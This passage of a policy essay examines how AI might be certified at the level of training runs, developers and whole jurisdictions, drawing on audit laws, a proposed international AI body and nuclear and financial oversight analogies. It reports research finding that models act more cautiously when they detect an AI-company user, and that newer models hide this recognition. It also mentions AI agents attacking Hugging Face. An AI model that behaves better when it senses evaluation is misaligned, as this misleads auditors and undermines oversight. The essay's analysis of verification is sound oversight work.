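The penalties are also small. A developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first penalty is no more than the estimated cost of a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit, and only 0.2% of the $500 million revenue threshold for the audit requirement. Bad publicity will probably do more than the fines to make companies comply.

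### Rules on who may audit

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary credential above it. As Mondaq points out, neither law requires developers to get an audit.

Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 without registering. A covered audit is one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An investigation like METR's, which a company arranges for other reasons, would probably not be covered.

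Registration has looser requirements than licensing. Auditors must describe their services, the standards they apply and the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, but they don't have to pass a test. The register will carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it. The state's Government Operations Agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the state's accountancy board investigates instead.

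The law is stricter about the contents of an audit report, which must list its limitations, including material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor was given. A reader could then see that an auditor had no access to a particular system. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Illinois requires publication but doesn't require the report to list such gaps. A law that required both publication and a list of gaps would be better than either existing law.

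SB 813 covers "independent verification organisations" (IVOs), auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants propose their own tests and methods, and the agency decides whether these are good enough. IVOs may charge market rates to the companies they assess but may not tie the fee to the result. They must report each year on their methods and on changes to their funding. The agency must write procedures for suspending IVOs, taking into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor record-keeping and cybersecurity lapses.

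The credential gives developers one legal reason to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified by the agency is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq interprets this as possible protection for the company. But the text refers only to an audit having taken place and doesn't require the company to have passed, so a court could equally use a bad audit to show that the company knew about the problem.

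Nine days after signing the laws, the governor issued Executive Order N-9-26, which speeds up both schemes. The agency must now publish its requirements for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than before. Mondaq gives two different dates for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

The order also brought in a group of national experts. The agency had until 16 November 2026 to send the governor recommendations, developed with those experts, on four ideas:

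- placing IVOs inside frontier companies
- having IVOs verify the companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify
- wider reporting of serious incidents, to include loss of control over a model.

The second idea would change California's system most. The state already has rules on who may conduct audits, and if it made that verification compulsory, it would add a duty to undergo them. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted by MLex (2026), expects the two laws to lead to audit requirements of this kind.

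### Promises to hire an auditor

The president and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The president said he would name someone to oversee it. Breaking a promise made in the accord isn't illegal, though a company that does so risks embarrassment and possibly political trouble.

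Assessors may find it easier to win support for deeper changes when audits are voluntary. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argues in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organisations often do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, worries more about companies running tests for show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

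Her concern seems the more serious one for certification. A company can decline a voluntary audit to protect its secrets or save money, so outsiders learn little from a refusal. Under a compulsory scheme, refusing is evidence of a violation, and even a company that does only the minimum has to open its records to someone.

### When the developer pays

Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR acknowledged a similar influence on its editing of the July findings. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor paid a flat $1 million this year may still want another $1 million next year.

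Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares AI audits with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Shopping for an auditor can make a pass much less informative. Suppose any one auditor would catch 80% of non-compliant developers and wrongly fail 5% of compliant ones. Someone who thought a developer was 50% likely to be compliant should raise that estimate to about 83% if it passes. If developers can quietly try up to three auditors and show only a favourable report, a non-compliant developer has a 49% chance of getting a pass, and a pass should raise the estimate to only about 67%.

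This assumes that the three auditors make independent mistakes. Real auditors would see much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and shopping among them would help a cheating developer somewhat less. Illinois limits this by requiring publication once the developer receives a report. A developer could still sound out several auditors before hiring one, or end a contract before the auditor finishes.

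**Assigned auditors.** Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed. Pooling would weaken the tie between an auditor and its client, but a developer that still chose its own auditor could choose a lenient one. A regulator should therefore assign the auditor as well. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its act, so it could collect audit fees the same way. The regulator would have to know which auditors could handle which systems, and developers would object to opening their most sensitive records to an auditor they had not chosen.

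**Several auditors at once.** More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to give several groups the same access as their own safety staff, with full editorial control. If every group publishes its findings, using several auditors reverses the effect of shopping for an auditor. In the example above, a non-compliant developer would have less than a 1% chance of satisfying all three auditors. But 14% of compliant developers would fail at least one audit, so someone would have to settle disagreements.

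**Cooling-off periods.** AB 1405 bars auditors from staffing an audit with anyone who worked for the developer on the audit's subject in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the developer the next day. The prospect of a job may influence an auditor more than a past one, which would make the dropped restriction more useful than the one California kept.

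A ban lasting several years might deter some of the best candidates from becoming auditors, because the same small group of experts moves between companies, research groups and government. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to carry out California's frontier AI law, had 13 writers and five advisers. By the time it was published, one writer worked at Anthropic, another worked for a California state agency, and one adviser was at OpenAI.

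California's agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports misconduct. A developer that receives a lenient audit won't complain, and the public may never see the report. The auditor's employees are most likely to know, and AB 1405 protects them if they come forward. An inspector could also repeat a random sample of audits without waiting for complaints. If an auditor softened one report out of ten every year and the inspector repeated two of the ten, the inspector would have a 20% chance of picking the softened report in any one year and a 67% chance of picking at least one over five years.

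### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers. Brokers must join and fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes a similar body for AI developers. Google and its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, have backed the idea, and Thomas cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped to develop a version of it.

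In Thomas's design, the body's staff would audit how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. A model would have to pass safety tests before anyone could use it, even inside the company. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing, and the supervising agency would handle large fines and suspensions. A developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the agency and finally to a federal court.

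Thomas argues that such a body could write rules faster than an agency and pay the roughly $1 million a year he thinks it would take to attract each engineer. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom, but says it never has. A hundred engineers at that salary would cost $100 million a year, or $10 million to $20 million for each of the five to ten American firms at the frontier. That is many times the price of a single AAL-2 audit.

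His other argument is political. Since the ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, but he would have no such power over a private board. In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable a newly released model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both companies got the restrictions lifted through informal negotiations. A certificate from an agency that works this way would mainly show that the government had no current objection to the company.

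### Capture and fit

The companies could end up controlling their own regulator. To prevent this, Thomas would give independent governors two or three more seats than the industry, much as FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. He also expects members to want strict enforcement against their rivals. This is plausible for a rule that burdens some companies more than others, but no member would push to enforce a rule that is inconvenient for all of them.

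The design makes capture easier by requiring candidates for independent seats to win majority support from the industry governors as well as from the independent ones. On a board the size of FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block anyone they considered too strict. Thomas wants independent governors whom the industry respects, but this rule lets the industry veto its own overseers. He would also let the supervising agency veto candidates, but that doesn't help if the industry governors have already blocked the strict ones.

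The small number of frontier developers is also a problem. Thomas wants members to elect the industry's governors so that no company owns a seat. But with only five to ten American members, most would probably have someone on the board anyway, and those governors would rule on their own companies' direct competitors.

The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, doubts that a private regulator would stay private. Congress gave US stock exchanges wide freedom to govern themselves in 1934, then expanded the SEC's control over them in 1975 after gaps appeared. Courts also interpret the Constitution as letting private bodies help to regulate only if public officials keep the final say. In a preliminary ruling in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had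 reviewed the case.

With weak supervision, the body would exercise public power without public accountability, but with strong supervision it would lose the speed it was created to provide. Thomas avoids part of the problem by leaving suspensions to the agency. But if a model can't be released until it passes the body's tests, failing them has much the same effect as a suspension.

Cato proposes several smaller private bodies instead, such as one for cyberattacks and one for biological risks, each answering to an agency that already knows the subject. The government would keep the power to impose sanctions and bans. That split is sensible, but dividing the work by subject would suit compute verification badly. Nobody can assign a chip-hour to cybersecurity or biology without knowing what the chip was doing, so no single body would have a reason to check the whole ledger. Cato would leave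 common questions, such as which models count as frontier models, to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and compute accounting would have to go there too.

### Auditors and methods

No one seems to have published a count of the people qualified to audit a frontier developer. The 200 signatures on the evaluators' letter are a poor substitute, because some signatories are researchers who don't carry out audits. California's register will eventually provide a count of firms, but it will include auditors of all kinds of AI systems, and they won't have to show that they could audit a frontier developer.

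Yearly audits might not need many people. If ten developers each needed a team of ten for four months, the total would be about 33 full-time auditors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, would want larger teams. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. AI companies also want to employ such people, and keeping evaluators on site all year would add to the shortage.

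The lack of established audit methods is a bigger problem than the number of auditors. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and California tells them to use recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, its representative told legislators that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The criticism is fair, although auditors are unlikely to develop good standards before anyone hires them. SB 813 at least requires the agency to convene safety experts and engineers from competing companies to help identify standards.

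The models may also behave differently for different auditors. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot.

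An auditor working through an employee's account could therefore see better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that random samples don't help auditors anticipate new problems. Certifiers would need both samples of ordinary use and tests designed to provoke failures, and they should vary the identity they present in those tests.

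### Checks on runs and compute records

Neither the Illinois act nor the two California laws require checks on individual training runs or on compute records. In Illinois, the definition of a frontier model depends on the total compute used for training, including later fine-tuning, but the auditor checks compliance with a different section. A developer that undercounted its compute could conclude that the act didn't apply to it and never hire an auditor.

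An Illinois auditor might still examine compute, but only if the developer has made a commitment about it in its safety framework. The act requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so if a developer had promised to log every large run, the auditor would have to check the logs. A developer can avoid this check by leaving the promise out of its framework.

Thomas's proposal comes closer. His examiners would look at training itself. He would fund the body through a levy on compute providers, set as a percentage of spending on compute. To collect the levy, the body would need to know how much compute each provider had sold. Those records could also help it check a developer's ledger, though Thomas proposes the levy only as a source of money. The records would be less useful for checking a company that trains on its own chips and sells no compute.

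California could add compute checks without passing another law. SB 813 lets the Government Operations Agency decide what an independent verification organization (IVO) must be able to do, and the agency is writing those criteria now. It could ask applicants to show that they can match a developer's chip-hours to its declared work and re-run part of a training run. Developers would still be free not to hire an IVO.

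## Certifying a jurisdiction

Illinois can fine a developer that skips its audit, but it has no power over a developer in a country without such a law. That developer's models can still do harm in Illinois, because users can reach them over the internet and thieves can copy the weights. Governments therefore have a stake in how other governments supervise AI. A jurisdiction certificate is meant to show them whether a country, or a group of countries such as the EU, makes its developers follow agreed rules.

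### The International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than companies or projects. National regulators would go on licensing and inspecting developers. An American laboratory would open its records to American officials, not to an international staff that might include a rival's spies. The IAIO would review the regulators. The scheme has six steps:

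1. Governments agree on minimum standards. Trager and colleagues would start with threats to public safety from the most capable models, where they think states' interests overlap most. States could still differ on matters such as privacy. The IAIO would work with national regulators on standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulators themselves.
2. The IAIO reviews each state, checking whether it has put the standards into law and whether it can reliably enforce them.
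3. A state that passes gets a certificate. A state with few inspectors of its own could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly.
4. Participating states ban imports of AI products unless every jurisdiction in the supply chain has a certificate.
5. They also stop exporting AI chips and other sensitive inputs to uncertified states.
6. After some years' notice, the IAIO could make both bans a condition of keeping a certificate.

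Each state would enforce the standards through its own trade law, so the IAIO would not need a treaty giving it special powers. A few governments could set up the organisation and let others join later, but none has yet done so.

Sanctions often fail because each state would rather leave the costs of enforcement to others. The last step addresses this problem. Under the IAIO's rules, a state that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk its own certificate, so states could safely avoid imposing sanctions only by coordinating with each other. This should work against a small country acting alone. It would work less well if a large economy left with several allies, because the remaining members would have to choose between a damaging trade war and ignoring their own rule.

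### Trade bans as a sanction

The import ban is hard to apply to anything except AI itself. A German company could take a freely available model from an uncertified state, fine-tune it and use it to write the software in a washing machine. A customs officer inspecting the machine would not be able to tell where the code came from. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They describe how certifiers trace timber from one certified owner to the next, and note that techniques exist for marking digital files. But a mark on a model's weights does not carry over to every piece of code the model writes.

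An import ban would probably work best on products with a known seller, such as subscriptions to models or cloud services. But it would have little effect on a state that trains models only for its own use.

Chips are much easier to withhold than software, and an export ban directly limits what an uncertified state can train. The ban doesn't remove chips the state already has, and it encourages the state to make its own.

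Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study of international treaties, which found that those with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects. But according to its title, treaties have mostly failed to produce those effects. The study therefore supports including trade measures but gives little reason to expect them to succeed.

### The military exclusion

The IAIO would cover only civilian AI, which Trager and colleagues define as all AI except systems built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They wanted to start there because companies were doing most of the leading work. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with an estimated $3 billion from the US government. They also thought that waiting for arms control would take too long, and that methods tested on companies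 might later help to monitor armies.

However, the state decides which projects are under its direct authority. A state with a million H100-class chips could label 100,000 of them military, which would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Every statement on the certificate could still be true, even though the certificate would not cover that run.

National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act excludes systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that comparable exclusions exist across its sample. Governments often keep their military AI rules unpublished, so an outsider reviewing a state's laws can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

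As a partial solution, each state could declare how many chips it reserves for military use, without saying how it uses them, and accept a limit on the number. Other governments could compare that figure with production records and their own intelligence. But the figure would interest a rival's defence planners, so states might refuse to give it or give a false one.

### Civil aviation

Trager and colleagues base their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how states oversee aviation and publishes each state's level of compliance. Its audits cover five areas of regulation, including a state's aviation laws, and three areas of implementation, including licensing and how officials resolve safety problems. If a state seems unable to oversee its airlines or airports properly, ICAO can publish a "Significant Safety Concern".

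National regulators enforce ICAO's standards because ICAO can't ground an aircraft itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can prohibit a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that their government doesn't meet the standards. China accepts foreign flight-crew licences only if they meet the same standards.

Thailand is an example. In 2015, ICAO published a concern about how Thai officials certified airlines. The FAA lowered its own rating of Thailand that December, which stopped Thai airlines from adding services to the United States. Thailand put its airlines through certification again, and ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

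This is evidence that outsiders can find fault with a supervisor and get it to change. It also shows that passing an international assessment doesn't guarantee market access, because importing states make their own decisions. An IAIO certificate would be less useful to a developing country if the largest markets could ignore it for years.

Certifying jurisdictions is easier in aviation than in AI for two reasons. First, local inspectors can board a foreign aircraft when it lands in their country, but a training run stays abroad. Second, no government gains a strategic advantage from unsafe airliners, so ICAO's auditors rarely deal with a state that wants its own oversight to fail.

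### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its reviewers grade a state's laws against 40 recommendations and then grade the authorities' results against 11 "immediate outcomes". Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO's reviews to include a similar test of results.

The two sets of grades can differ a lot. In 2022, the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012, but that many still had serious trouble taking effective action. A review of AI laws alone would probably greatly overstate how well states supervise AI.

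The FATF places states with significant weaknesses on a "grey list" while they work through an agreed plan, and keeps a separate "black list" for the most serious cases. Neither list is legally binding, but banks and investors treat a listed country as a risk. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The size of the effect depends on their statistical model, but the estimate suggests that a published list can hurt a state even when no government formally punishes it.

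A jurisdiction can also get a good overall verdict despite one serious weakness. In the FATF's 2016 review, the United States got the lowest possible grade for preventing criminals from hiding behind companies, because investigators often couldn't find out who really owned them. But it did well on most of the other outcomes and stayed off the grey list. Similarly, a state with excellent incident reporting but no compute accounting might pass an AI review on its average grade, even though a secret training run there would go undetected. The IAIO should therefore make compute accounting a requirement that good grades in other areas can't offset.

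### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally focused on declared nuclear material at individual facilities. Under the standard agreement of the early 1970s, its inspectors compared each facility's records with the material they found, and used seals and cameras to detect whether anyone had moved it. They wanted to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kilograms. Similar facilities got similar inspections, whichever state they were in.

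After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear-weapons programme, partly at the same site as facilities the IAEA had been inspecting. The agency could have assessed every declared facility correctly and still been wrong about whether Iraq had a weapons programme.

In 1997, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. For a state that accepts the protocol, the agency can reach a "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Inspectors draw on satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and information from other governments as well as their own visits. The agency also began to plan inspections around the state as a whole. Its analysts work out the most plausible ways each state could acquire material for a weapon, and inspectors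 concentrate on those.

From about 2012, Russia and several other states complained that this invited subjective and unequal treatment. Two states with identical reactors might get different numbers of inspections because analysts judged them differently, and those judgements might rely partly on information from a rival's intelligence service. In 2014, the IAEA responded by listing six factors it would consider, including a state's nuclear industry, its own system for accounting for nuclear material and how well it cooperates. The list limits the inspectors' discretion, but someone still has to judge how well a state cooperates.

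The complaint is reasonable, but returning to uniform inspections would restore the weakness that Iraq exploited. AI inspectors could reduce the conflict by using a published formula, such as Shavit's for sampling chips, to set a minimum level of inspection for every state, then adding inspections for reasons the rules list in advance. Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six ways of verifying an agreement, but caution that third parties struggle to check intelligence agencies' claims. Inspectors should therefore be able to start an inspection because of a rival's tip, but should never withdraw a certificate on that basis alone.

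### How much a state certificate proves

A certificate for a state shows that supervision exists and perhaps that it works. It contains no direct evidence about any chip, so its value depends on what the state's own inspectors do in data centres and laboratories.

IAIO reviewers could check a regulator's inspections by repeating a random sample of them, much as a state could do with private audits. This is a good way to find careless work by an honest regulator's staff, but it won't reveal a data centre that the regulator has agreed never to visit.

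A government might be behind a forbidden run itself, which limits how far a certificate can reassure a sceptic. Suppose a state's inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs and never raise a false alarm. A sceptic who was 50% sure that the state had no forbidden run should be 91% sure after a clean report. But if any forbidden run would have a one-in-five chance of being the government's own, with inspectors told to ignore it, the effective detection rate falls to 72% and the sceptic should be 78% sure. Even perfect inspectors would raise that only to 83%, because the remaining doubt is about the government.

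When a state is known to be the developer, its inspections of its own project prove nothing to other governments, which would need inspectors, sensors or informants that the state doesn't control. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that it will probably remain possible to evade the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. However, a state can do more than a company to frighten its employees into silence, so the methods available now are least reliable for state projects, where reviewers most need them.

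The United States would be an awkward first candidate because the Illinois and California laws and the White House accord don't require checks on training runs or compute records. A reviewer could report that some supervision exists, but not that anyone would notice a forbidden run. Probably no jurisdiction would pass today if the minimum standards required independent checks on compute, but without that requirement, a pass would give very little evidence of how a jurisdiction's chips were being used.

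### States with few chips

A country with 5,000 H100s would need about eight years to complete a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% utilisation. To get a certificate, it would still have to pass laws, hire specialists and host reviewers. Much of this work is the same for a country with a million chips, so the country with 5,000 would bear a far heavier burden per chip. Having the IAIO monitor companies directly would reduce that burden, but the country would then depend on foreign experts to supervise its own industry.

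The IAEA offers a simpler arrangement, called a small quantities protocol, to states with little or no nuclear material. The protocol originally suspended most routine obligations. In 2005, the agency's board concluded that this was a weakness in the system and tightened the terms.

A similar arrangement for AI could let a state declare its chips, accept occasional counts and skip the rest of the review as long as its total stayed low. The limit would have to account for states combining their chips, because 32 countries with 5,000 chips each could complete the same run in about 90 days if they could link their data centres well enough.

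### States under export controls

The United States already controls access to chips partly by country, without any certification. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres in other countries.

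A Malaysian company and an American one could therefore build identical data centres in the same town, with the same tenants, and only the Malaysian company would need a licence. US officials may find it easier to punish the American company, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But the licence requirement doesn't depend on how well either company checks who rents its chips.

A jurisdiction certificate could be fairer here, because Malaysia could earn easier access by showing that its regulator checks tenants properly. Baker and colleagues make the related argument that the United States might not need to ban exports to whole countries if it could verify how buyers used the chips. American companies could then sell more, they argue, while the government still blocked military uses.

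China has little reason to expect such a bargain. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that NVIDIA's H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. President Trump has suggested selling China the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. China has no reason to accept reviewers in exchange for chips if the United States will withhold its best ones whatever China does.

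The threat of losing chips may also be weakening. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own supply, though he thinks its industry is probably many years behind. As that gap closes, an export ban will do less damage, and inspectors will need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's to keep a complete inventory of chips.

### States that write the standards

Countries with advanced industries usually want more say over the rules, and may stay out if they don't get it. The IAEA guarantees board seats to the ten members that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues mention weighted votes and permanent seats as other ways to keep powerful states involved. They would also give seats on the IAIO's board to technical experts, civil-society groups and states without frontier developers.

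The nuclear system also exempts some powerful states from its main obligations. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. The treaty's other members must accept inspections of all their peaceful nuclear activities.

A similar exemption for the leading AI states would defeat much of the purpose of a certificate. Trager and colleagues cite data showing that 27 of 36 significant machine-learning systems in 2022 came from the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Other governments would also find these states hard to punish, since few could afford to stop buying American AI or selling to China. Sanctions would therefore work best on the states least likely to host the most dangerous runs.

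The leading states, for their part, object that reviewers might steal their secrets. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets. Having national regulators inspect the laboratories reduces this risk, but foreign governments then have to trust those regulators. No arrangement fully satisfies both sides, but a scheme for rivals would at least have to give each the same access to the other.

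### What governments have agreed

In November 2023, the United States and China were among the countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which committed them to cooperate but created no inspections. They went further in September 2026, announcing a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments' announcements. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

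InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that the White House had not specified which incidents would justify using the US-China channel for AI incidents or what each side would have to disclose. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two governments to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

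The two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but doesn't list any. Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives a more general account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

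None of these announcements provides for verification, and neither government has agreed to declare its chips, admit inspectors or let the other check a training run. Compute evidence would do little to verify the military promise, because a power meter can't show whether an officer approved an attack. The promise also covers the area where Trager and colleagues expected the slowest progress, while the two governments have agreed on no binding standards for civilian developers.

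An exchange of testing methods could still be a start on the first of the IAIO's six steps, since governments can't agree on minimum standards until each knows roughly what the other means by a test. The incident channel is more immediately useful, but it depends on each government knowing what its companies have done. Until OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, it could not have told Washington whose agents were responsible, and if the target had been Chinese, Washington could not have told Beijing.

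In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He may be right about mutual inspections, but each government could require incident reports from its own companies without waiting for the other, and anyone assessing either state would want to see those requirements in place.

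## Choosing a level and combining levels

A regulator with a limited number of inspectors must divide them among checking runs, auditing developers and, in an international scheme, reviewing other governments. The table compares the three units of certification, assuming methods that exist now or are nearly ready.

| | Training run | Developer | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | Grows with the number of runs; re-running samples takes storage, spare chips and a secure place to work | About $1 million or more for a moderate audit, plus staff time and wide access to secrets | Low for each developer, high for a government that needs laws, inspectors and foreign reviewers |
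| Discriminating power | Good for a run's size, poor for a short stretch of forbidden training | Good for weak controls, poor for deliberate concealment | Good for missing laws, poor for runs that the government hides |
| Unequal treatment | A size limit spares small models that may be as dangerous | Heavier on small firms | Heavier on states with few chips, and hard to enforce against powerful ones |
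| Evidentiary strength | Fairly strong for the declared run, if forging its record is hard; none for other runs | Moderate for declared work, weak for hidden work | Weak if the government itself may be cheating |

### The disputed cells

The burden of run certificates depends on what counts as a run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rules based on training compute place little burden on the industry, because only a few companies can do frontier runs and each does one or two a year. This is reasonable if only pre-training runs count. Ten companies doing two runs each would need 20 certificates a year. If each company also updated one model weekly and every update needed a certificate, they would need another 520.

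The ability of run checks to distinguish between runs is also less useful than it looks, because a run's size is a weaker guide to the model's capabilities than it used to be. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to get frontier capabilities without crossing a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using unusually large amounts of compute for inference. Even a perfectly accurate size check would not flag any of these. None of the threshold regimes that *Beyond Training* reviews imposes obligations on inference, but a developer audit can cover it.

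Jurisdiction certificates can be unfair to individual developers because they give every developer in a country the same grade. A careful developer loses access to chips and foreign customers if its country fails the review, while a careless one in a certified country keeps both. Letting developers in uncertified countries apply for direct international inspection would be fairer, but it would also relieve some of the pressure on their governments to improve.

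The levels are harder to rank by strength of evidence. A run check can compare the developer's claims with evidence from the chips, so it may convince a sceptic more than an audit based on interviews and company documents. But the run check supports a much smaller claim, because it doesn't cover the developer's other chips.

### When a flag is right

In this invented example, a regulator checks 1,000 runs, 5 of which break the rule, and audits 20 developers, 2 of which are careless.

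| | Run check | Developer audit |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 20 |
| Cases with a real problem | 5 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 10% |
| Correct flags | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| False flags | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 44% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.05% | 3.6% |

The audit's flags are right more than twice as often as the run check's, even though the audit has a lower detection rate and a higher false-alarm rate. This is because one developer in ten is careless, while only one run in 200 breaks the rule. If one developer in 200 were careless, only 3% of the audit's flags would be right. If one run in ten broke the rule, 83% of the run check's flags would be right.

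The two checks also measure different things, since a careless developer might not have broken any rule yet and a careful one might break a rule by mistake. The 44% is the chance that a flagged developer has poor controls, so a regulator can't use it to decide whether to stop a particular run.

The audit's figures also rest on very few cases. With two careless developers, the audit has a 49% chance of catching both and a 9% chance of missing both. Even if it caught both, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 16% to 100%. Catching five forbidden runs out of five would still leave an interval from 48% to 100%. A regulator therefore can't learn either detection rate from ordinary results and has to plant known violations.

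The checks are more useful together. Suppose each developer does 50 runs, and four of the five forbidden runs belong to the two careless developers. On average, a flag is then correct 45% of the time at developers that failed their audit and 10% of the time at those that passed, so the regulator should investigate the first group sooner. But it can't stop checking the second group, because 42% of the forbidden runs would be at developers that passed.

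### Fewer checks for approved developers

A regulator could reward a good audit by checking fewer of the developer's routine runs. Suppose an approved developer does five large runs and 45 routine ones a year. If the regulator checks all five large runs and nine randomly chosen routine ones, it does 14 checks instead of 50, but the chance of catching a forbidden routine run falls from 90% to 18%.

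That is acceptable only if a routine run can't do much harm, so the definition of "routine" can't depend on size alone. The research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face was about as large as a public one. The regulator should add up the compute of all the runs that led to a model, and should never treat a run as routine if it trains the model on dangerous skills or prepares it for much wider permissions.

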